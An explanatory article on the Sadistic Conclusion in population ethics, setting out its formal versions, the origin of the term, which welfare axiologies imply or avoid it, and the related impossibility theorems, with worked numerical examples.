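# The Sadistic Conclusion in Population Ethics

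## What the Sadistic Conclusion says

The Sadistic Conclusion is the claim that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than to add people whose lives are worth living. It comes from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Few find the claim attractive in itself, but it matters because several theories that otherwise seem reasonable imply it. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whose work popularized the name, tests theories by whether they avoid it.

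In *Future Generations*, a doctoral thesis at Uppsala University, Arrhenius (2000) describes a population of one person whose welfare is 11, on a scale where lives above zero are worth living and lives below zero are bad. The population can grow by either nine people at 1 each or one person at −3. Adding the nine produces ten people with a total welfare of 20 and an average of 2. Adding the one produces two people with a total of 8 and an average of 4. Anyone who ranks populations by average welfare must therefore rank adding one person with a bad life above adding nine people with lives worth living.

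### Welfare, populations and the Repugnant Conclusion

In population ethics, welfare is how good or bad a whole life is for the person who lives it. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls a life neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with nothing good or bad in it for the person, and positive or negative if its welfare is higher or lower than that. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain affect welfare, would call a life without either neutral. Other accounts of welfare may set the neutral level elsewhere. For example, a hedonist would count a life of a few happy days as positive, but someone who thinks a good life also needs things such as knowledge and friendship might not.

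Zero stands for a neutral life, not for never having existed. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) point out in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* that people who do not exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say that somebody gains by coming into existence. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, builds on a suggestion of the philosopher John Broome to define the zero point without comparing existence with non-existence. A person's life is neutral at a given time if going on in the same way would be exactly as good for the person as stopping there. A life is good for someone if it is better for that person than a life that is neutral at every moment, and bad if it is worse.

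A population axiology is a theory that ranks all logically possible populations, including those of different sizes, as better or worse. A population here is a finite set of lives. The axiology is welfarist if it ranks populations only by people's welfare. An axiology ranks outcomes without settling what anyone ought to do about them. The comparisons assume other things are equal, so rights and promises do not affect the ranking.

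The simplest welfarist axiology is total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare. It implies that for any population of very good lives, there is a better, larger one whose members' lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit set out this implication, the Repugnant Conclusion, in 1984, and it is the view's best-known difficulty. Parfit's wording, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes, starts from at least ten billion people, but the arithmetic works on any scale. Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) compares ten people at welfare 10, a total of 100, with 101 people at welfare 1, a total of 101. Sakamoto describes a welfare of 1 as barely surviving in poverty. If the ten were each at 1,000, 10,001 people at 1 would have the larger total.

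Arrhenius argues in his thesis that people object to the Repugnant Conclusion because of the comparison it makes. Someone can think the lives in the large population are fine as far as they go and still refuse to rank that population above the small, very happy one. The Sadistic Conclusion is also a claim about how two populations compare.

The theories that imply the Sadistic Conclusion appeal to people mostly because they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism avoids it by ranking populations by average welfare, critical-level utilitarianism by subtracting a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up, and variable-value views by behaving like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. These theories usually violate the Mere Addition Principle, which says that adding people with positive welfare, without affecting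 anyone else, never makes a population worse. Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, found that principle very hard to deny: "How could a population get worse by just adding people with positive welfare?" Yet average utilitarianism implies that it does in the case at the start of this section, where adding nine such people lowers the average from 11 to 2.

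Arrhenius and Bykvist also noticed that if a theory gives up the Mere Addition Principle, so that adding many positive lives can lower a population's value, it is usually possible to find a few negative lives whose addition would lower it by less. They offered this as a reason for suspicion, but it isn't a proof, since the maximin rule, which ranks populations by the welfare of their worst-off member, is an exception. Under maximin, adding someone at 1 to a population where everyone has 10 makes things worse, which violates the principle. But adding someone at −1 instead would be even worse, and maximin never ranks adding negative lives above adding positive ones.

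### A comparison of two additions

Arrhenius states the Sadistic Conclusion formally as an existence claim. There are populations A, B and C such that everyone in A has positive welfare, everyone in B has negative welfare, and

B ∪ C is better than A ∪ C.

B ∪ C is the population made up of everyone in B and everyone in C. A and B must each contain at least one person. C is the starting population, which may be empty, and its members have the same welfare whichever group is added. A theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion if at least one choice of A, B and C fits the description.

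A and B can differ in size, and in practice the conclusion depends on that difference. If the groups were equally large, the newcomers in A would be better off than those in B and everyone else would be unaffected, so hardly any theory would rank adding A lower. But one extra person in A can be enough to reverse the ranking. If the existing population is one person at 100, adding two people at 1 brings the average to 34, while adding one person at −1 brings it to 49.5. Sakamoto admits that a ban on all such rankings may seem too strong, since it forbids ranking the addition of even a large crowd of barely worthwhile lives as worse than the addition of a single life slightly below zero. Sakamoto replies that the paper's main results would survive if the ban covered only additions that differ in size by at most one person.

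The conclusion compares two possible additions to a population, so it does not imply that adding a bad life is good. In the case from the thesis, adding the person at −3 lowers the average from 11 to 4. By the average standard this is a serious loss, though a smaller one than the alternative. Arrhenius has a separate test for whether adding negative lives can ever be an improvement, the Negative Mere Addition Principle, which states that adding people with negative welfare, without affecting anyone else, makes a population worse.

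Average utilitarianism also implies that adding a life with negative welfare can make an outcome better. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of two people with welfare levels of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average. Critical-level utilitarianism avoids this implication but still implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level is 2, a life at −1 counts for −3, so adding it always makes the outcome worse. Four lives at 1 count for −1 each, or −4 in total, so adding them is worse than adding the one life at −1.

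The name "Sadistic Conclusion" expresses a reaction to the ranking, and some people who defend the ranking object to the name. Nobody in these cases inflicts suffering or enjoys it, and the formal statement includes no agents.

In the thesis, Arrhenius turns the conclusion into a requirement, the Non-Sadism Condition, under which adding any number of positive lives must be at least as good as adding any number of negative ones. A theory that ranks every pair of populations violates this condition exactly when it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. A theory that leaves some pairs unranked can violate the condition without implying the conclusion. If the two additions are incomparable, the negative one is not better, so the conclusion does not follow, but the positive one is not at least as good either, so the theory still violates the condition. Arrhenius makes this complaint about an incomplete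 version of critical-level utilitarianism.

### The strong version, and a confusion of names

The Strong Sadistic Conclusion, also from Arrhenius's article, is the claim that for any population of only negative lives, there is a population of only positive lives that is worse. For example, under critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level again at 2, a hundred people at −50 count for −52 each, or −5,200 in total. A population of 5,201 people at 1 is worse, because they count for −1 each, or −5,201 in total. If more people suffered, or suffered more severely, a large enough population of people at 1 would still be worse.

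The strong version has no starting population and compares two whole populations, one with only negative lives and one with only positive lives. A theory that implies it therefore also implies the plain Sadistic Conclusion, with C empty, but the reverse does not hold. Average utilitarianism is the clearest example of a theory that implies only the plain version. It always ranks the positive population above the negative one when there is no starting population, because only the positive population has a positive average. It implies the plain version only because adding people to a population with a high average can lower that average.

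Writers use the two names inconsistently. Blackorby and colleagues use simply "the sadistic conclusion" for a claim of the strong kind, that every all-negative population is better than some larger all-positive one. They cite Arrhenius for it and report that average utilitarianism avoids it. Sakamoto uses the same name for the addition version and reports that average utilitarianism leads to it. For example, if ten people are at 10, adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Both reports are correct on their own definitions, and they do not disagree about what average utilitarianism implies.

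The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes the conclusion in terms of adding lives, but its version is more sweeping: for any number of lives at any negative level of welfare, there are situations in which adding them would be better than adding some number of positive lives. Bykvist leaves out the starting population and says only that some population of miserable lives may be better than a much bigger one of lives worth living.

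| Wording | What it compares | Which negative lives | Does average utilitarianism imply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic Conclusion in Arrhenius and Sakamoto | Two additions | Some | Yes |
| "Sadistic Conclusion" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Two additions | Any | Yes |
| "Sadistic conclusion" in Bykvist | Two whole populations | Some | No |
| Strong Sadistic Conclusion in Arrhenius; "sadistic conclusion" in Blackorby and colleagues | Two whole populations | Any | No |

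Average utilitarianism therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion only when there is a starting population. A starting population makes no difference under critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up each person's contribution separately, so the people in C contribute the same amount to both sides and cancel out. This may be why writers interested mainly in critical levels, such as Bykvist, compare whole populations rather than additions to a starting population.

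The Very Sadistic Conclusion is another name for the strong version. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, use it for the claim that, for any population of terrible lives, a sufficiently large population of good lives is worse. The quantifiers are in the same order as in the strong version. Asheim and Zuber credit the idea to Arrhenius, whose thesis uses "Very" where the article of the same year uses "Strong".

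### Where the term comes from

The name goes back at least to August 1995, the date on the essay by Arrhenius and Bykvist. A Swedish government agency, NUTEK, had sponsored them to write about the moral aspects of energy use, and a chapter on duties to future generations took them into population ethics. There they examined a view on which the sheer quantity of welfare stops counting once it reaches a limit, so that beyond the limit only the average matters. They showed that on this view adding a million people at −1 can be better than adding two million at 1, and called the result "probably the most repulsive one formulated in this essay". (The averages they print, 4.5 and 4, fit a starting population of one million at a welfare of 10. The essay says ten billion, in which case either addition would move the average by less than two thousandths of a unit, though the ranking would be the same.)

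Arrhenius presented earlier versions of the impossibility paper at conferences in Montreal in June 1995, Lille in January 1996 and New Orleans in April 1997. The Montreal conference took place two months before the date on the joint essay. *Economics and Philosophy* published the paper in 2000, and the Uppsala thesis is dated 17 April of the same year. Most later writers cite either the paper or the thesis. Bykvist credits the thesis and mentions the joint essay in a footnote, while Sakamoto dates the coinage to 2000, although the joint essay had used the term five years earlier.

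## Which theories imply it, and how

### Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100. Adding one life at −10 gives eleven people with a total of 990 and an average of 90. Adding ten lives at 50 gives twenty people with a total of 1,500 and an average of 75. The average view therefore ranks adding one bad life above adding ten lives that are half as good as the existing ones.

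If m people at welfare w join n people whose average is Q, the average changes by

m(w − Q) / (n + m).

Under average utilitarianism, the effect of adding people depends on how far their welfare is from the existing average, regardless of whether their lives are good or bad. If that average is 100, one person at −10 is 110 below it, while ten people at 50 are a combined 500 below it. If the average would still be positive after adding the bad lives, adding enough people at some lower positive level instead would reduce it further.

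Average utilitarianism ranks additions to a population by their effect on the average, however small. Among a million people at 100, adding one life at −10 lowers the average by about 0.00011, and adding three lives at 50 lowers it by about 0.00015, so adding the life at −10 ranks higher. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that when enough people exist regardless of which addition is made, average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at those people's average. In a large and happy world, the average view therefore treats adding any life below a very high level as a loss.

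Parfit objected to the average view with a different case, "Hell Three", which Arrhenius quotes. Everyone in Hell Three has a life much worse than nothing, except the sadistic tyrants who make the others suffer. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children born there will suffer slightly less than everyone else. On the average view, people ought to have the children because this would raise the average. For example, leaving out the tyrants, if ten people are at −100, adding a child at −90 raises the average to about −99.1.

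Hell Three is not a case of the Sadistic Conclusion, despite its tyrants, because it compares adding a negative life with adding no one. But the same fault in the average view can produce the conclusion. In the same hell, adding one person at 1 raises the average to about −90.8, while adding a thousand people at −50 raises it to about −50.5, so the view ranks adding the thousand bad lives above adding the one good life.

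### Variable-value views

The average view also gives no weight to the number of good lives. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, discusses Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who are both at 100 and could create a hundred people at 99 without any effect on themselves. Doing so would lower the average to about 99, so the average view opposes it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka had suggested in 1983 that extra people add a lot of value when there are few people and little when there are many. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea a precise form, called theory X′, which multiplies average welfare by a function of population size:

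V = f(n) × Q, where f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ and k is between 0 and 1.

The number k determines how quickly the value of extra people declines. If k is 0.9, the multiplier is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three, and it approaches 10 as the population grows. When the population is small, the multiplier is close to the number of people, so V is close to total welfare. Once the multiplier is near its limit, V depends almost entirely on average welfare.

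Arrhenius starts with one person at welfare 100 and sets k to 0.9. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of 2.71 × 34, or about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94. The larger population's higher multiplier doesn't make up for its lower average.

In large populations, theory X′ can favour adding terrible lives over adding excellent ones. Suppose a thousand people are at welfare level 100. Adding another thousand at 99 lowers the average to 99.5, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 99.8. The multiplier is almost exactly 10 in both cases, so the theory favours adding the person at −100.

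Ng accepted that the theory violates the Mere Addition Principle, but argued that a k close to 1 would preserve the principle in the more compelling cases, where the newcomers are not much worse off than everyone else and the population is not very large. Arrhenius replies that the violations remain outside those cases, and that a high k makes the theory behave more like total utilitarianism. For example, if k is 0.999, the multiplier stays below 1,000. Six thousand people at welfare level 1 then have a value of about 998, slightly more than ten people at level 100, who have about 996. If k is 0.9, the ten people have a value of about 651 and the six thousand have about 10.

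*Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2022) shows that Arrhenius's result holds for every multiplier that has a ceiling. Views whose multiplier has no ceiling imply the Repugnant Conclusion, and may imply the Sadistic Conclusion too. *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears 2020) considers views that use a power of population size as the multiplier, such as its square root. On the square-root view, adding two people at welfare 1 to one person at 100 gives a value of about 58.9, while adding one person at −1 instead gives about 70, so the view implies the Sadistic Conclusion. It also implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

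Theory X′ also has the fault that Hell Three exposes. With k at 0.9 and ten people at −100, adding someone at −40 raises V from about −651 to −649.

### Critical-level utilitarianism

If c is the critical level, critical-level utilitarianism ranks populations by

V = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c).

With a critical level of 30, one life at −30 counts for −60. Four lives at 10 count for −20 each, or −80 in total, so Blackorby and colleagues note that the single bad life ranks above them. Three lives at 10 would tie with it. More generally, n people at −v rank above m people at a positive level p below the critical level whenever

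m > n(v + c) / (c − p).

The right-hand side is always finite, so a large enough number of people at p will exceed it. The theory therefore implies the strong version too. The starting population cancels out.

A lower critical level only increases the number of people required. If it were 11, it would take 42 people at 10 to rank below one person at −30. If it were zero, no positive life could fall below it, and the theory would be total utilitarianism. Blackorby and colleagues report that even if the critical level varies with population size, every such view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the strong version.

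Arrhenius points out a related problem that involves no bad lives. If the critical level is 30, ten people at welfare level 10 count for −200 and thirty people at 20 count for −300. The second population ranks lower even though it is larger and perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than anyone in the first.

According to Asheim and Zuber, critical-level utilitarianism implies the strong version because it sets no limit on how much added lives at a given level can matter. If the critical level is 30, for example, every extra person at 10 subtracts another 20 from the total. Their own theory limits the combined effect of such additions.

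### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

Asheim and Zuber put everyone in order from worst-off to best-off and give each person a smaller weight than the one before. In its simplest form, their theory is

V = β(u₁ − c) + β²(u₂ − c) + β³(u₃ − c) + …,

where u₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, β is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and c is zero or a positive critical-level parameter. The full version first converts welfare with an increasing function.

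Let β be 0.5 and c be zero. One person at 100 has a weight of 0.5, so V is 50. If one life at −1 is added, V = −0.5 + 25 = 24.5. If two lives at 1 are added instead, V = 0.5 + 0.25 + 12.5 = 13.25. The theory therefore ranks adding the bad life above adding the two good ones.

The added people lower V mainly by reducing the weight of the person at 100. A neutral life, which contributes nothing itself, would move that person into second place and cut V from 50 to 25. A second neutral life would cut it to 12.5. Two barely positive lives therefore lower V more than one barely negative life does. Bossert and colleagues use this effect to show that the theory implies the Sadistic Conclusion for every discount factor.

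The theory escapes the strong version. If β is 0.5, the weights always add up to less than 1. With c at 30, any number of people at 10 therefore count for more than −20 in total, and any population of positive lives counts for more than −30. One life at −30 counts for exactly −30, so every population of positive lives ranks above it. But one life at −10 counts for −20, and two lives at 1 count for −21.75, so milder suffering can rank above positive lives even when there is no starting population.

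Asheim and Zuber also prove that, in versions of the theory where the function that converts welfare has an upper bound, some additions of negative lives are so bad that no addition of positive lives ranks below them, whatever the starting population.

The weights create a difficulty in large populations. If two populations are both multiplied by the same large enough number, the theory ranks them almost as leximin would. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, and the next worst-off only to break a tie. With a discount factor close to 1, the number must be larger, but the effect still occurs.

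### Theories that escape

Under total utilitarianism, a life adds exactly its own welfare to the value of a population. Adding lives with positive welfare therefore always raises the total, and adding lives with negative welfare always lowers it, so the Sadistic Conclusion cannot arise. However, total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

Sider's theory, which Arrhenius calls GV, avoids both. It lists people with positive lives from best-off to worst-off, and separately lists people with negative lives from worst-off to best-off:

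V = (u₁ + ku₂ + k²u₃ + …) + (v₁ + kv₂ + k²v₃ + …).

Here the u's are the positive levels, the v's are the negative levels, and k is again between 0 and 1. An added person with a poor but positive life goes at the end of the list of u's, so everyone else's weight stays the same, unlike under the rank-discounted theory. If k is 0.5 and one person is at 100, adding two people at 1 gives 100.75, and adding one person at −1 gives 99.

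Sider proves that adding a positive life always raises V. If the new person joins partway down the list, everyone behind them moves back one place. Each place then has someone at least as well off as its previous occupant, and the list gains another positive term at the end. Adding a negative life lowers V for the same reason. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because the value of a population at any one welfare level has an upper limit. With k at 0.5, the total value of people at level 1 stays below 2, however many there are.

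But GV gives the most weight to the best-off. With k at 0.5, two people at 10 have a value of 15, while one person at 13 and another at 5 have a value of 15.5. GV ranks the second pair higher, though it has less total welfare and is less equal. Raising k to 0.99 does not solve the problem for large populations. Suppose 900 people are at 100 and another hundred are at 90. Raising one of the 900 to 101 would outweigh cutting each of the hundred to 40. Sider presented the theory to show that a compromise between the total and average views could satisfy the Mere Addition Principle, but declined to advocate it, partly because of its "rather extreme results with respect to distributive justice".

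Arrhenius reports another objection to GV that Bykvist suggested. In a world where many people already have hellish lives, GV gives almost no weight to one more such life but full weight to the first life barely worth living. It therefore ranks adding both lives above adding neither. This differs from the Sadistic Conclusion because the added lives are a mix of good and bad.

Maximin also escapes the Sadistic Conclusion, but it is at the opposite extreme from GV, since no benefit to others, however large, can compensate for a loss to the worst-off. It ranks a million people at welfare 100 and one at −1 below a million and one people at 1. It also ranks one person at 11 above a billion people at 10.

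Sakamoto constructs another ordering that avoids both the Sadistic and Repugnant Conclusions by adding two quantities. The first rises with people's welfare, summed after a transformation, but has a ceiling. The second is based on the geometric mean of everyone's welfare and is zero if anyone has a neutral or negative life. Adding negative lives lowers the first quantity and reduces the second to zero, so adding them can never rank above adding positive lives.

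A single neutral life can greatly affect how Sakamoto's ordering ranks a population. Suppose the first quantity runs from 0 to 1 for populations without negative lives. A population of one person at welfare level 2 then has a value above 2, while a population of a billion people at 1,000 and one person at zero has a value below 1. Sakamoto acknowledges that if a population is happy enough, no further gain to its members can make up for adding one neutral life.

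| Theory | Sadistic Conclusion | Strong version | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Yes | No | Adding negative lives can be an improvement |
| Ng's theory X′ | Yes | No | Adding negative lives can be an improvement |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | A larger, equal population of better-off people can be worse |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Yes | No | The worst-off get almost all the weight in large populations |
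| Total utilitarianism | No | No | The Repugnant Conclusion |
| Sider's GV | No | No | Less equal distributions with less welfare can be better |
| Maximin | No | No | No gain to others can offset a loss to the worst-off |
| Sakamoto's ordering | No | No | One neutral life can outweigh any gain to others |

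## Why it is hard to avoid

### The theorem of 2000

The theories that avoid the Sadistic Conclusion all have some other implication that most people reject. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that this is true of every complete welfarist ranking, given a few conditions that are hard to dispute.

Ng had already shown in 1989 that the Mere Addition Principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion for anyone who has nothing against equality. Suppose ten people are at welfare level 100. According to the principle, adding a thousand people at level 1 does not make things worse, and it brings the average to about 1.98. It would be better if all 1,010 people were at level 2, because total welfare would be higher and equally shared. So 1,010 people at level 2 are better than ten at level 100, and the same reasoning works for any starting population of very happy people. Many philosophers responded by giving up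 the Mere Addition Principle. Parfit, for example, told Arrhenius that most people find it easy to believe that adding lives only just worth living makes an outcome worse. Arrhenius therefore left the principle out of his theorem and relied instead on the condition that a theory should avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.

The theorem is that no complete welfarist ranking can satisfy three conditions and also avoid three conclusions. The Dominance Condition is that if populations A and B are the same size, and everyone in A is better off than anyone in B, then A is better. The Addition Principle is that if it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number of people who are worse off still. The Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle is that for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative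 welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare. The three conclusions are the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, let 100 be a very high level of welfare, let 1, 2, 3 and 4 be very low positive levels, and let −1 be slightly negative. A theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must rank some population of very happy people at least as high as any population at these very low positive levels. Suppose that ten people at 100 are enough, and that n in the priority principle is also ten.

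The first stage shows that adding eleven people at 4 to the ten people at 100 is at least as good as adding 2,010 people at 3. By assumption, the ten people alone are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as the ten at 100 together with 2,010 at 3, because the second population is the same size but unequal and has a lower average, about 3.5. Adding the 2,010 people is therefore no improvement on the ten alone. If adding the eleven people at 4 does not make things worse, it is at least as good as adding the 2,010. If it does make things worse, the Addition Principle implies that adding the 2,010 is at least as bad, because they are more numerous and at a lower level.

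The second stage puts five populations in a chain, where each is at least as good as the next. Only the step from the second to the third relies on the requirement to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion.

| Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|
| 2,020 people at 2 | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: the next population is the same size, unequal, and has an average of 1.98 |
| 20 at 100 and 2,000 at 1 | No Sadistic Conclusion: both populations add people to the same 20, and only the next one adds a negative life |
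| 20 at 100 and one at −1 | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: ten excellent lives and one slightly bad one, against eleven at 4 |
| 10 at 100 and 11 at 4 | The first stage |
| 10 at 100 and 2,010 at 3 | (End of the chain) |

The last population has 2,020 members, all at 3 or above, so by Dominance it is better than the first, where everyone is at 2. But the chain implies that the first is at least as good as the last, which is a contradiction. If a theory needs more than ten people in either role, the argument still works with larger numbers in the large groups.

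Every theory must reject at least one step of the argument. Total utilitarianism rejects the claim that ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 at 4. The average view rejects the step that uses the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding the 2,000 people at 1 lowers the average to 1.98, while adding the one person at −1 leaves it at about 95. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 30 rejects the same step. Sider's GV rejects the comparisons that favour equality, and maximin rejects the priority principle.

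The theorem covers only rankings by welfare, but Arrhenius argues that appealing to other values does not avoid the contradiction. The conditions can be limited to populations that are equally good in every other respect. For instance, Dominance is less convincing if the better-off people are criminals who do not deserve their good fortune, but the contradiction still arises when such differences are excluded. The proof also assumes that every pair of populations can be ranked, which some philosophers deny.

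### The link with Mere Addition

Arrhenius observed that theories which violate the Mere Addition Principle "tend to imply" the Sadistic Conclusion. Franz and Spears proved that, for nearly every theory economists have defended, violating the principle does imply the conclusion. Like Arrhenius's theorem, their result concerns the plain version of the conclusion.

They assume a complete and transitive ranking of populations with three further properties. The Pareto axiom is that in a population of fixed size, raising someone's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. Continuity means that if one population is better than another, it remains better after small enough changes in welfare. Consistent Expansion means that if adding some number of people at a given welfare level makes a population worse, adding some larger number at that level makes it worse still.

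Suppose a theory violates the Mere Addition Principle, so that adding one positive life makes some population worse. Pareto implies that adding a neutral life instead would be even worse. Consistent Expansion implies that adding some larger number of neutral lives would be worse than adding one. Continuity then implies that this ranking still holds if the one life is slightly negative and the many are slightly positive. The theory therefore ranks adding one negative life above adding several positive ones.

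The average view follows this pattern. If ten people are at 10, adding one neutral life lowers the average to about 9.1, and adding two lowers it to about 8.3. If the one life is instead at −1 and the two are at 1, the averages are 9 and 8.5, so adding the negative life still ranks higher than adding the two positive ones.

Maximin violates the Mere Addition Principle, but the argument does not apply to it because it fails Consistent Expansion. Adding one neutral life to ten people at 10 lowers the minimum welfare to zero, and adding a million more neutral lives leaves it there. Since adding them all is no worse than adding only the first, a small change in welfare cannot turn the comparison into a case of the Sadistic Conclusion.

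The converse, that the Mere Addition Principle rules out the Sadistic Conclusion, needs another axiom, Negative Expansion, under which adding negative lives never makes a population better. If adding positive lives never makes it worse, as the Mere Addition Principle requires, then adding positive lives is always at least as good as adding negative ones. Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of −2 satisfies the Mere Addition Principle but violates Negative Expansion, and it implies the Sadistic Conclusion. A life at −1 counts for +1 and a life at 0.5 counts for +2.5, so adding three lives at −1 ranks above adding one at 0.5. Franz and Spears know of nobody who defends such a view.

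Their result makes it harder to treat the Sadistic Conclusion as a much worse fault than denying Mere Addition, as most writers on the subject do. Anyone who denies Mere Addition to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must also accept the Sadistic Conclusion, unless their theory treats neutral lives much as maximin does.

### Independence from unaffected people

Blackorby and colleagues start from the idea that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to how its outcomes are ranked. They describe a parent with a disabled child. If the parent spends extra resources on the child, the parent has a welfare level of 6 and the child 5. If the parent has a second child instead, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Euclid, long dead, has the same welfare in both outcomes. If Euclid's level was 4, the average levels are 5 and 4, so helping the first child is better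 on the average view. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better.

The axiom of utility independence rules this out. Under this axiom, the ranking of two outcomes may depend on how many people exist and are equally well off in both, but not on how well off those people are. Blackorby and colleagues report that no ranking that satisfies this axiom and four basic axioms, and has nonnegative critical levels, can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the strong version of the Sadistic Conclusion. The basic axioms are Pareto, continuity within populations of the same size, impartiality between people, and the existence of a critical level for every population. Any theory that avoids the plain version of the Sadistic Conclusion also avoids the strong one, so no such ranking can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the plain version either.

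The conflict arises because only critical-level views satisfy both the basic axioms and utility independence. In these views, the critical level can vary with the number of people but not with their welfare. Any such view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the strong version of the Sadistic Conclusion.

Blackorby and colleagues also construct a view, restricted critical-level utilitarianism, that gives up independence. With its parameter set at 30, it gives a population one of three scores:

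- the sum of everyone's welfare minus 30 each, if average welfare is above 30;
- the average divided by 30, minus 1, if the average is above zero but no higher than 30;
- total welfare minus 1, if the average is zero or below.

Any population with a positive average scores above −1, and any other population scores −1 or less. A population of negative lives therefore never ranks above one of positive lives, so the view avoids the strong version. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because populations with averages above 30 always outrank those with averages below 30.

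The plain version of the Sadistic Conclusion still follows. Suppose the starting population is one person with a welfare of 100. Adding one life at −1 gives an average of 49.5 and a score of 70 − 31 = 39. Adding four lives at 1 gives an average of 20.8, which falls in the middle band, and a score of about −0.31. So the view ranks adding the one bad life above adding the four good ones.

The view also makes the ranking depend on Euclid's well-being again. If the parameter is 2 and Euclid's level was 10, helping the first child scores 15 and having the second scores 14. (Blackorby and colleagues print 18 for the second score, though they draw the right conclusion.) If Euclid's level was −14, the scores are −4 and −3, so the ranking reverses.

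### Variable-value views and an exception

Bossert and colleagues do not assume independence. Their theorem, which uses the plain version, covers every view that ranks perfectly equal populations by

f(n) × (a − γ),

where n is the number of people, a is the welfare each of them has, γ is a fixed reference level, and f is a positive multiplier that never falls as the population grows. Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism all fit this formula, as does Ng's theory.

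The formula leaves open how to rank unequal populations, so Bossert and colleagues add a limit property. If enough people at one level of wellbeing join any group, the resulting population must be at least as good as one of the same size with everyone slightly below that level, and no better than one with everyone slightly above it. They prove that any view of this kind that has the limit property and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

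Suppose a very large number of people are at 100 and γ is 30. Adding one person at −1 gives a population at least as good as one with everyone at 99, which has a positive value. Adding an enormous number of people at 1 gives a population no better than one with everyone at 2, which has a negative value because 2 is below 30. Adding the person at −1 is therefore better than adding the people at 1. If γ is zero, a view can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only if f has a ceiling. Once the starting population is large enough for f to be close to that ceiling, adding more people cannot increase f enough for a level of 2 to match a level of 99.

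Sider's theory (GV) and some forms of maximin avoid the Sadistic Conclusion by violating the limit property. GV gives the best-off person full weight no matter how many people are added, and maximin does the same for the worst-off person. Violating the property is not enough, however, because rank-discounted utilitarianism also violates it and still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Bossert and colleagues also describe a ranking outside their class that has the limit property and avoids both conclusions as they define them. It places every one-person population above every larger one, and otherwise ranks by total welfare. But their definition of the Sadistic Conclusion requires at least one person in the starting population. If the starting population can be empty, as Arrhenius allows, this ranking places adding one person with welfare −1 above adding two people with welfare 100 each.

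Sakamoto's ordering is a more serious exception. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and the plain Sadistic Conclusion while satisfying Pareto, continuity, impartiality and the axiom that transfers from better-off to worse-off people never make things worse. It drops the assumption that making everyone in a population of positive lives well enough off could make up for adding one neutral life.

Sakamoto proves that keeping this assumption along with the others would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. If the Sadistic Conclusion is ruled out, adding one life just above zero is at least as good as adding a million just below it, and adding a million just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below it. As all these levels approach zero, continuity implies that adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding a million, or any other number. Suppose that raising ten people from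 100 to 200 would make up for adding one neutral life. It would then also make up for adding 100,000 of them. Sharing the total welfare equally would give everyone about 0.02 and would not make things worse, so the same number of people at 0.03 would be better than the original ten at 100.

Sakamoto's ordering therefore fails Consistent Expansion, as maximin does. It also violates Arrhenius's priority principle. In a large and happy enough population, one slightly negative life reduces the part of the value based on the geometric mean to zero, and no fixed number of excellent lives can make up for that. Sakamoto considers the ordering unacceptable because of the damage a single neutral life can do. Another of Sakamoto's orderings keeps the assumption about neutral lives and gives up continuity instead. Positive lives matter in it only for breaking ties between populations whose negative lives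 are equally bad, so adding a single slightly negative life outweighs any gain to happy people.

### A weaker condition

Someone might accept the Sadistic Conclusion when the choice is between one life at −1 and many lives at 1, but not when the negative lives consist of constant torture. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) presents a theorem intended to cover this position too. It uses the Weak Non-Sadism Condition: there is some negative level of welfare, and some number of lives at that level, such that adding any number of positive lives is at least as good as adding those negative lives, whatever the starting population.

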